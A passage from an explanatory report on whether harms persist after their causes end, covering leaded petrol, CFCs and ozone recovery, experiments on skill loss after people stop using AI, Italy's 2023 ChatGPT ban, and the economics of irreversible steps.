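The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to trace them from one census to the next, and compared them with operators in cities that had not yet automated. The comparison matters because many women at the time left paid work when they married, with or without automation. Ten years later, the operators whose exchanges had automated were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or not working.

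Economists call such lasting damage to a person's career scarring. It is not evidence of hysteresis, because the automatic exchanges stayed. We cannot know whether the women would have returned to their former jobs and pay if the old switchboards had come back.

The damage also didn't show up in a city's overall employment figures, because younger women found other work. In Lancashire, by contrast, the queues for poor relief disappeared within a year or so of the war, but the towns remained smaller than they would otherwise have been. Whether a shock seems to have passed can therefore depend on whether researchers follow individuals, age groups or places.

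A true test of hysteresis in workers requires a case where the lost jobs came back. The spinners who lost their jobs in the cotton shortage of 1862 would be good candidates, since the mills were busy again a few years later. But Hanlon had only the number of people in each city by county of birth, which shows roughly how many moved but not how individuals fared.

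## Leaded petrol and CFCs after they were banned

Governments have almost completely withdrawn leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, but both are still doing harm. These pollutants make it easier to see why harm can outlast its cause than cities or careers do, because lead in the soil and gases in the air don't depend on what many people expect and decide.

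Harm can persist for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Reason | How the harm continues | What could end it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly decaying stock | The substance is still in the air or soil | Removing the substance |
| Damage already done | The exposure has ended, but the injury remains | Treating the injury |
| Equipment still in use | Old products go on releasing the substance | Collecting and destroying the products |
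| New stable state | Conditions are back to normal, but the system does not return | A push large enough to move it back |

Lambiotte's model, in which people can stay dependent on AI after a temporary price cut ends, is an example of a new stable state.

### The end of leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1922 to stop engines from knocking. In 1924 dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital after suffering convulsions, and five died. Even so, almost all petrol contained lead until the 1970s. The United States then phased out leaded petrol over two decades, completing its ban in 1996. China and India had also stopped using it by 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign to help poorer countries do the same. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), the last sales ended in Algeria in July 2021.

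Doctors measure exposure in micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). The World Health Organization's guidelines recommend intervening when a child's level reaches 5. *Testing Homes for Potential Sources of Lead Exposure* gives the share of American children aged one to five who were above that level:

| Years | Children above 5 µg/dL |
|---|---|
| 1976–1980 | Over 99% |
| 1988–1992 | 33% |
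| 1999–2000 | 10% |
| 2013–2014 | 0.6% |

*Diabetes and Exposure to Environmental Lead (Pb)* reports that the average blood lead level fell from 13.7 to 3.2 µg/dL between 1976 and 1994. Blood lead can fall this quickly because it mostly reflects recent exposure. Other sources of lead were also removed in this period. The United States banned lead paint in homes in 1978, and manufacturers stopped making lead-soldered food cans in 1991. The paint ban probably explains little of the early fall, because it left the old paint on the walls. The effect of removing the cans is harder to separate from that of petrol.

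Blood lead has not returned to its natural level. The American average in 2005 was 1.5 µg/dL, more than 90 times the pre-industrial estimate of 0.016 µg/dL cited in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. Lead is an element, so it never breaks down. Lead from exhaust settled in soil and dust, where it stays until water or people move it. Wind and traffic can also lift the dust back into the air, and small children swallow it when they put their hands in their mouths.

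For a particular child, however, lead left behind by petrol may matter less than lead in old paint. The main sources of exposure differ between households, and at least a million American children are still exposed to enough lead to affect their schooling or later earnings.

### Damage that outlasts the exposure

Removing all this lead would not undo its effects on people who grew up with it. *Animal Models of Childhood Exposure to Lead or Manganese* reviews evidence that early exposure causes lasting cognitive deficits, even at levels too low to produce obvious symptoms. Children with high exposure often also grow up in poor housing or beside busy roads, which makes the effect of lead harder to isolate. Animal experiments help because researchers can choose which animals receive lead.

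Suppose someone has a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL at age two and 1 µg/dL at twenty. The second test looks normal, but their brain developed while the level was high. This is hysteresis in the individual, and it is also irreversible if no treatment can repair the damage.

A population can eventually recover completely from this damage, even though the injured people never do, because people born after the exposure ends gradually replace them. If everyone in a country lived to 80, the number of births was constant, and all exposure to lead ended overnight, half the population would still be people born before the change 40 years later. After 80 years, none would be.

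Real recovery takes about as long. The American children surveyed in 1976–1980 are now roughly 46 to 56 years old, and many will live into the 2060s. A child born in Algeria in 2020, when petrol stations there still sold leaded fuel, could live until 2100.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A layer of it high in the atmosphere, in the stratosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. CFCs destroy it in a few steps:

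1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they circulate for decades and some drift up to the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind.
4. The chlorine then loses its oxygen atom in another reaction, which frees it to attack more ozone.

One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica, where a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air. Clouds form in this air and increase the destruction, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

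British scientists reported the thinning of the ozone layer in 1985. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, the year's lowest ozone reading fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. (A layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level would measure 100 units.) On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible. Every country has since ratified it.

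### Gas in the air and gas in old refrigerators

The chlorine and bromine from these chemicals can remain in the atmosphere for decades to centuries, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). If a fixed fraction of a gas disappears each year, the amount left after t years is

S(t) = S₀ · e^(−t/τ)

Here S₀ is the amount when emissions stop and τ is the lifetime, the average time a molecule stays in the air. With a lifetime of 50 years, 82% of the gas is left after 10 years, 37% after 50 years and 14% after 100 years. Half of it is gone after about 35 years.

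This calculation assumes that emissions stop at once, but a ban on production does not empty the products that people already own. CFCs are still leaking from building insulation and landfills. Suppose that the air contains 100 units of a gas with a 50-year lifetime, and that old equipment contains another 50 units and leaks 4% of what it has left each year:

| Years after production stops | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
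|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the air, if there is no old equipment | 100 | 82 | 37 | 14 |
| In the air, with 50 more units in old equipment | 100 | 97 | 60 | 25 |

With the old equipment, the ban seems to have achieved almost nothing after ten years. In the first year, about 2 units disappear from the air and about 2 units leak from the equipment. The amount in the air takes 50 years to fall to 60 units, compared with about 26 years without the equipment.

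Preventing leaks from old equipment is easier than removing CFCs from the air, because people can collect old refrigerators and destroy the CFCs in them. The House committees were worried about this kind of persistence when they compared Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment.

### The recovery dates

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP assess the ozone layer every four years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) schedules the full 2026 report for release at the end of 2026. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gave a similar estimate in November 2026, reporting that researchers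 expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s.

Forecasts of when ozone-depleting gases will return to their 1980 level have moved later. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a study of this date by Megan Lickley and colleagues. The 2006 assessment projected 2049. The 2022 assessment projected 2066, so the expected wait had grown from 43 years to 44.

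Part of this delay is only a change in the forecast, because scientists revised their estimates of how long the gases last and how much ozone they destroy. The rest is a real delay, because old equipment contained more CFCs than expected, some companies produced banned chemicals without reporting them, and others made them legally as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol exempts feedstocks because experts thought only about 0.5% would leak, since a company that leaked more would be wasting its own materials. *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) describes a study led by Stefan Reimann that puts the figure at about 3.6%. If leakage continues at that rate, the recovery date moves from 2066 to 2073. With no leaks, it would be 2065. These dates probably refer to when the gases return to their 1980 level, which would explain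 why they are much later than the WMO's date of 2040 for ozone in most of the world.

Feedstock leaks are new emissions, so they differ from the four reasons for persistence. When harm continues after a ban, it may be partly because the cause has not stopped.

### Why this is lag

A small change to the decay formula shows why CFCs cause lag and not hysteresis. If E is the amount emitted each year, the stock S in the air changes as

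dS/dt = E − S/τ

The stock settles at E · τ, annual emissions multiplied by lifetime. With emissions of 2 units a year and a lifetime of 50 years, it settles at 100 units, whether it started at 0 or 500. When emissions end, it can settle only at zero, whereas the magnet has two stable states when there is no field. Old equipment delays the fall but does not change where it ends, because the equipment eventually runs empty.

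The evidence so far is against the ozone layer having a second stable state, in which it would stay depleted even after the chlorine disappeared. Sunlight continually makes new ozone from oxygen, and the hole has begun to shrink while most of the excess chlorine is still there. By 2025 the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the hole. If the gases returned to their 1980 level and a large hole still opened every spring, that would be evidence of hysteresis, but nobody will be able to check this for several decades.

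A single year's ozone hole can mislead in either direction about the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. WMO (2026) measures its severity by the mass of missing ozone, which peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and its average area at the height of the season was 25 million square kilometres, about a third more than the 18.7 million of 2025.

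Chlorine cannot explain this jump, because the concentration of a gas with a 50-year lifetime falls by only about 2% a year after emissions stop. The American weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), attributes the jump to an unusually powerful polar vortex. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. This comparison holds the weather constant, so it isolates the effect of the chemicals.

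The difference between lag and hysteresis may not matter to a person living through it. Someone born in 1980 who lives in the far south will be 86 in 2066 and will have spent most of their life under a damaged ozone layer. If that damage gave them skin cancer, the cancer will not disappear when the layer recovers.

### What made withdrawal possible

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, but leaded petrol stayed on sale for 97 years after the refinery deaths of 1924. Measurement may explain part of the difference. Satellites soon showed that the hole was the size of a continent, and researchers identified its cause within a few years. The refinery deaths proved that large doses of lead were dangerous to workers, but the effects of small doses on children were much harder to show, especially since nearly every child had lead in their blood,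 leaving almost no unexposed group for comparison.

Substitutes also helped. Susan Solomon, a chemist who helped identify the cause of the ozone hole, told Winn that chemical companies are usually willing to switch because thousands of other chemicals are available. But companies make some of the substitutes from ozone-depleting feedstocks, which leak.

Governments can also regulate a limited number of factories more easily than millions of motorists and refrigerator owners. They could control CFCs where companies made them, and lead where refiners added it to petrol. The petrol campaign was still not simple. A tribute in UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’* credits governments in developing countries, thousands of businesses and millions of ordinary people.

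Withdrawal still depends on enforcement. After 2010, monitoring stations detected more CFC-11, one of the main banned gases, than declared sources could explain. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the extra emissions probably had very little effect so far. But if manufacturers put the gas into insulating foam, they must have made about six times as much as had escaped, and the rest would leak out later. Even if they phased out production over the following ten years, ozone recovery would take about two years longer.

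## What remains when people stop using AI

In models of skill erosion, people who rely on AI lose skill, but the models differ on whether it comes back. Researchers can test both points by taking AI away and measuring what people can do without it. Most have measured this within minutes of removing it, which is enough to detect an after-effect but not to tell whether it lasts.

### What a study needs to show hysteresis

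People who lose a useful tool usually do worse than they did with it. An accountant without a spreadsheet works more slowly, but that does not mean that spreadsheets have damaged the accountant's arithmetic. As Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out, the relevant comparison is with what people could have done unaided if they had never had the AI. A study that aims to show hysteresis in people therefore needs:

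- a baseline, meaning a test of unaided ability before people use AI, because someone who does badly afterwards may always have done badly
- real withdrawal, with some check that people have stopped using AI
- a comparison group that never had AI, because people also improve, forget and get tired without it
- a follow-up long enough for people to relearn what they may have lost.

Without a long follow-up, lag can look like hysteresis. If former AI users started 10 points behind the comparison group and the gap halved with each month of practice, they would still be 8.5 points behind after a week but less than 0.2 points behind after six months.

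The main studies meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| What people did | Baseline | AI withdrawn | Comparison group | Time of last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions and reading | In two of three experiments | Yes | Yes | Minutes later |
| School mathematics | Earlier grades | Yes | Yes | Minutes later |
| Programming with a new library | Nobody knew the library | Yes | Yes | Straight afterwards |
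| Colonoscopy in Poland | Yes | Only on some days | No | While AI was still in use |
| Colonoscopy in Norway | Yes | Yes | No | Months later |
| Discussing a false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two months later |

### Tests taken minutes later

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, but only one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and both groups did three more problems unaided. The group that had lost GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

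Part of this gap probably came from a flaw in the study's design. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but an AI user who could not do fractions could still pass by asking the AI for the answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, so the people left in the comparison group were probably better at fractions from the start than those left in the AI group.

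The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples, so both groups lost a form of help before the final problems. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with former AI users solving 71% of the problems and the comparison group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, former AI users answered 76% of the questions correctly and the comparison group 89%.

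Missed practice is a more plausible explanation than lost skill, since adults are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The comparison group had just done a dozen problems alone and had seen the correct solution after each mistake.

Lower effort may also have contributed, since nobody earned more for a correct answer and the AI users had become used to getting answers at once. Skipping explains only part of the gap. AI users also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted, 71% versus 83% for the comparison group in the first experiment and 79% versus 83% in the second. Some people may have typed a careless answer instead of pressing "skip".

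How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. The groups had similar scores before the AI appeared, but people chose how to use it, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task.

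Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey, which they reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Some classes practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a version with safeguards, which gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest practised without AI. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the pupils without AI:

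| | Practice problems solved | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 127% more | No difference |

The 17% loss is less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned AI by class, and there were only 44 classes. Students in the same class tend to have similar results, so the study has less independent evidence than its number of students suggests. Six of the 13 classes with the ordinary chatbot also had teachers who taught no classes in the other groups, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's.

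Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods suited to a small number of classes. Their best estimate was still a loss of about 5 points out of 100, but the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5.

The practice gains held up well in the reanalysis. Pupils with the safeguarded chatbot scored 36 points higher out of 100 in practice than those without AI, but the reanalysis found no sign that they did better in the exam. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought these pupils had learned a great deal.

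Pupils took this exam minutes after practising, and its problems matched those they had just done. It therefore measures what they picked up that day, so we do not know whether the ordinary chatbot's users would have caught up after a week of normal lessons. The American experiments have the same limitation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effects last for hours or days.

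### Skills that people never learned

When people stop using AI, they can rely only on skills they have already learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and everyone had up to 35 minutes. They all then took a quiz without AI.

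The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they had practised the skill those questions tested.

Here too, people used the AI in different ways. Four programmers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the figures are only suggestive.

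Failing to learn a skill can do as much harm as losing one, for example if a company needs someone to check the AI's code, but researchers need different tests for each. To find out whether the AI group's disadvantage lasts, they could give both groups the same Trio lessons without AI and repeat the quiz. If the AI group caught up, the disadvantage was temporary. If its members had become used to delegating and learned less from these lessons too, the gap would remain or grow.

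At least one experiment found a longer-lasting disadvantage. In a randomised trial by André Barcaui, cited by Liu and colleagues, undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework still did worse later. Here too, the students seem more likely to have never learned the material than to have learned and forgotten it, because it was new to them.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. They then moved to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked their online participants not to use outside help. If former AI users were more likely to cheat on the final problems, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

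### Doctors who already had the skill

Evidence of lost skill has to come from people who were once good at the task. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. They averaged 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in 184 of these 648 patients instead of 145.

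Differences between the earlier and later patients explain little of this drop, as far as the records show. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, the reason for the examination is missing in more than a third of cases, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

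The study also had no comparison group of hospitals without AI, so the review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations. The first period began in September and the second ended in March.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. In eye-tracking research, doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is on, which points to a similar change of habit. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marks might search less actively without it, but could presumably correct that habit much faster than a real loss of skill.

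The Polish centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors kept using it between the examinations the researchers counted. The result therefore cannot show what happens after doctors stop using AI. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues write that they designed the study to generate hypotheses.

A Norwegian trial did remove the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across:

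| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes odds up to 24% lower, so a moderate loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. This comparison is rough because the two trials counted different kinds of growths.

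The two results are compatible if, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, doctors become less watchful while they use AI regularly and recover after they stop. The examinations in the last phase took place on average four to six months after those with AI, which left plenty of time to recover. If so, the Polish doctors' decline would be a temporary lag in readjusting to work without AI.

Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never lost any skill. They found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention. Some said its warning sound disturbed them. The less experienced doctors clearly benefited from AI, but they were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. A comparison group of trainees working without AI would have shown how much improvement to expect from experience alone.

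Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline even though AI remained in use elsewhere. This makes the Polish result less likely to be typical. The colonoscopy studies are evidence against a large permanent loss after a few hundred examinations with AI, but they provide little evidence about doctors who have used it for ten years or trained with it from the first day.

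### Shared errors and corrected beliefs

People who use the same AI may also become more alike. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which short stories written with AI resembled one another more than stories written without it. This similarity could come entirely from the AI's suggestions and disappear when people stop using it. To show that the writers had come to think more alike, researchers would have to compare what they later wrote without AI.

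Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vicente and colleagues trained 86 medical students on a simulated diagnostic task. Some of the students trained with an AI that was usually right but consistently wrong about one type of case. When the students later worked unaided, those who had trained with the AI got 26% of these cases wrong, compared with 1% for those who had trained without it. On the remaining cases, the AI-trained students made slightly fewer mistakes.

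The habit also spread to new, ambiguous cases. The AI-trained students gave the answer that matched the AI's error 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. If students in each group had the same odds of giving that answer and answered independently, two AI-trained students would agree on such a case 64% of the time and two others 52%. The AI-trained students' judgements thus remained more alike after the AI was removed, although one unaided session cannot show how long this lasts. Choosing between two diagnoses is also much simpler than writing a story.

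A better score after using AI can likewise reflect a changed habit rather than more skill. In another experiment with medical students, by Cabitza and Vicente, those who had received feedback on the AI's advice later got 56% of a set of difficult cases right, compared with 46–48% for students who had received advice without feedback. But the correct answer to all of these cases was "positive". The feedback group did worse on the other cases and about the same overall, so the students may just have become more likely to answer "positive".

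The clearest lasting effect is a benefit. Corbett and Tangen (2026) recruited 375 people who strongly held a false belief about psychology and divided them into three equal groups. One group discussed the belief with an AI that tailored its arguments to them, another read an accurate textbook passage, and the third talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Participants rated the strength of their false belief from 0 to 100 before the session, immediately after it, and again ten days and two months later.

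In the reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the AI discussion left the false belief 37 points weaker than the neutral conversation did. Two months later, the difference was 21 points. It had narrowed because the belief regained 6 points among people who had discussed it with the AI and lost 10 points in the neutral group, which had received no correction. Without a comparison group, researchers would have seen only the 6-point rebound and overestimated how much of the AI's effect remained.

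This study meets all four conditions, and its result comes closest to hysteresis, since one conversation still had a substantial effect two months later. But a slow lag would also fit the result. If the difference kept shrinking at the same rate, it would halve about every two and a half months and fall to roughly 1 point after a year. Another test after a year could show whether it had levelled off.

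Beliefs in the textbook group drifted back by a similar amount, so the persistence was not specific to AI. The AI group's advantage over the textbook group was 10 points at first and 8 after two months. Accurate beliefs may also be easier to keep than skills because they need less practice. Still, some benefits to skill may carry over. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a study by Lira and colleagues in which people who practised writing with AI later wrote better without it.

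### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Experiments take AI away from a few hundred people for a short time, whereas the block on ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 affected a whole country. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. It restored access on 28 April, after changing its privacy notices and controls.

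The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. At the same time, Italians increased their use of tools that get around internet blocks, such as Tor, which hides a user's location.

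Many programmers probably recovered because they had found a way back to ChatGPT or had switched to another AI tool, and some of the initial fall may reflect the time they spent looking for one. Relearning old skills is a less likely explanation, because two days is very little time to relearn anything, and ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so few people can have forgotten much.

The ban therefore doesn't meet the condition that people stop using AI, and the total output of Italian programmers cannot show whether anyone's unaided ability had changed. To find out, researchers would need to know who had relied on ChatGPT before the ban and who actually stopped using it.

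The ban was temporary, but it could also have had a lasting effect. If it did, some programmers who got used to working without ChatGPT in April would have used it less than similar programmers abroad long after access returned. A brief interruption could then have reduced dependence on AI, much as a brief period of low prices could increase it.

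## Which steps cannot be undone, and when it pays to wait

Some steps in AI are much harder to undo than others, and this affects whether it is better to act now or wait. OpenAI could cut off ChatGPT in Italy for a month and then restore it because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. If OpenAI had already published the model's weights, Italians could have kept running their own copies, and neither OpenAI nor the Italian regulator could have stopped them all.

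### What people can take back

| Step | What people can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a hosted model | Access, almost at once | Whatever customers have already made with it |
| Publishing weights | The official download and most lawful use | Private copies |
| Publishing a method | Very little | The paper, and the knowledge that the method works |
| Closing an institution | The loss of its budget and legal powers | The loss of experienced staff and of trust |

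A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can cut off any customer. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Customers who lose access keep the text and code they already have, but they may need months to move their products to another model.

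Published weights are hard to recall because every copy works as well as the original and needs no connection to the developer. If 10,000 people download a model and 99.9% of them delete it when the developer asks, ten people still have it, and any of them can put it back online. A ban would still stop most companies from using the model, but it would do little to stop criminals, who may be the reason for the ban.

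A developer can host a model for a year and then publish its weights, but it can't do the reverse. Hosting first therefore keeps both choices open.

An institution that has been closed can be only partly restored. A government that closes an AI testing institute can pass the same law and grant the same budget ten years later, but it cannot bring back staff who have retired or the trust of companies that used to share their models with the institute. Like the team in Battu's model, the new institute might need outside help to recover.

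### Whether people can uninvent a technology

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that technology can go backwards even in what looks like the hardest case, nuclear weapons. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from one another, like how to ride a bicycle. If weapons design stopped and the last designers died without training successors, the textbooks would survive but the tacit knowledge would not. Later designers would have to reinvent part of the bomb, so it would have been uninvented in a limited sense.

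MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that the physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 thought designing a bomb would be fairly simple once they had the nuclear material. They first planned for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

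Copying the American atomic bomb was also hard. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of it from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original took. Britain needed five years, even though it could call on more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries spent part of that time producing the nuclear material, so these figures do not measure how long it took to learn the missing skills.

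MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs could not replace their judgement. Most of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to say so, but the minority who favoured a ban did not disagree. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced American designers.

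They accept three limits to their argument. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not. People could learn some of the relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. And a crude weapon might require much less skill than the ones governments have built.

An American experiment supports the sceptics. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified information. They succeeded, so explicit knowledge can be enough to produce a credible design. But they did not have to build the bomb, and the Soviet and British programmes had most of their trouble with practical engineering.

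Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* objects that forgetting is unnecessary, because people abandon bad ideas they still remember, such as the physicist Edward Teller's proposal to melt Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs. But a weapon that would give its only owner great power is harder to abandon than a useless technology. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last. Governments would also have to dismantle the institutions and supply of materials behind the weapons, and change what the weapons mean to people.

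Technology can therefore go backwards when it depends on skills that people stop practising. This may be true of training a leading AI model, which probably also takes know-how that no paper contains. If every developer stopped training such models for a generation, their successors might struggle to start again. But running a model from a copy of its weights doesn't require knowing how to train it, so losing those skills would not undo the release of models that are already public.

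### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step should pass a stricter test than a reversible one if better information is expected. Suppose adopting a technology yields 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that it proves harmful, in which case using it in the second period causes a loss of 60 instead.

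| Choice | First period | Second period if harmless | Second period if harmful | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, reversible | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Adopt now, irreversible | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges anyway | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, but the truth emerges only through use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irreversible trial at a tenth of the scale | 1 | 10 | −6 | 7.8 |

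If people can reverse the adoption, they should adopt now, because they can stop as soon as they discover any harm. If they can't, adopting now is still worth 6, so anyone choosing between "now" and "never" would adopt. But waiting is better than both if people will learn whether adoption is harmful without having to adopt first. Waiting gives up 10 in the first period but avoids a 20% chance of losing 60, which is an expected loss of 12. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value."

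Adopting at once is sometimes better than waiting, even when the step is irreversible. With these payoffs, waiting is better only if the chance of harm is above one in six. At 10%, adopting at once is worth 13 and waiting is worth 9. Waiting can also do permanent damage. If the 10 in the first period represents patients the technology would have cured, some of them will die before the second.

The result changes if people can discover the harm only by using the technology. They would learn nothing by waiting, and adopting in the second period would be worth 8 − 12 = −4. If they waited, they would therefore never adopt and would get nothing, so irreversible adoption, worth 6, would be the better choice.

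People can also try to make adoption reversible. In this example, that would be worth 10, because it would raise the best available result from 8 to 18. A school that brings in AI tutors could keep some classes without them so that its teachers stay in practice. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, applies similar reasoning to governments and argues for radical efforts to keep options open if AI might transform society.

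### Learning by waiting or by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument for waiting to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the new technology cannot go back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even if it became clear that the models harm learning.

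Society becomes more confident with every year that passes without a disaster. If μ is the estimated probability that the technology is disastrous, then

dμ/dt = −λ · μ · (1 − μ)

where λ sets how quickly a disaster would show itself. In their example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is going to be one, arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do least damage.

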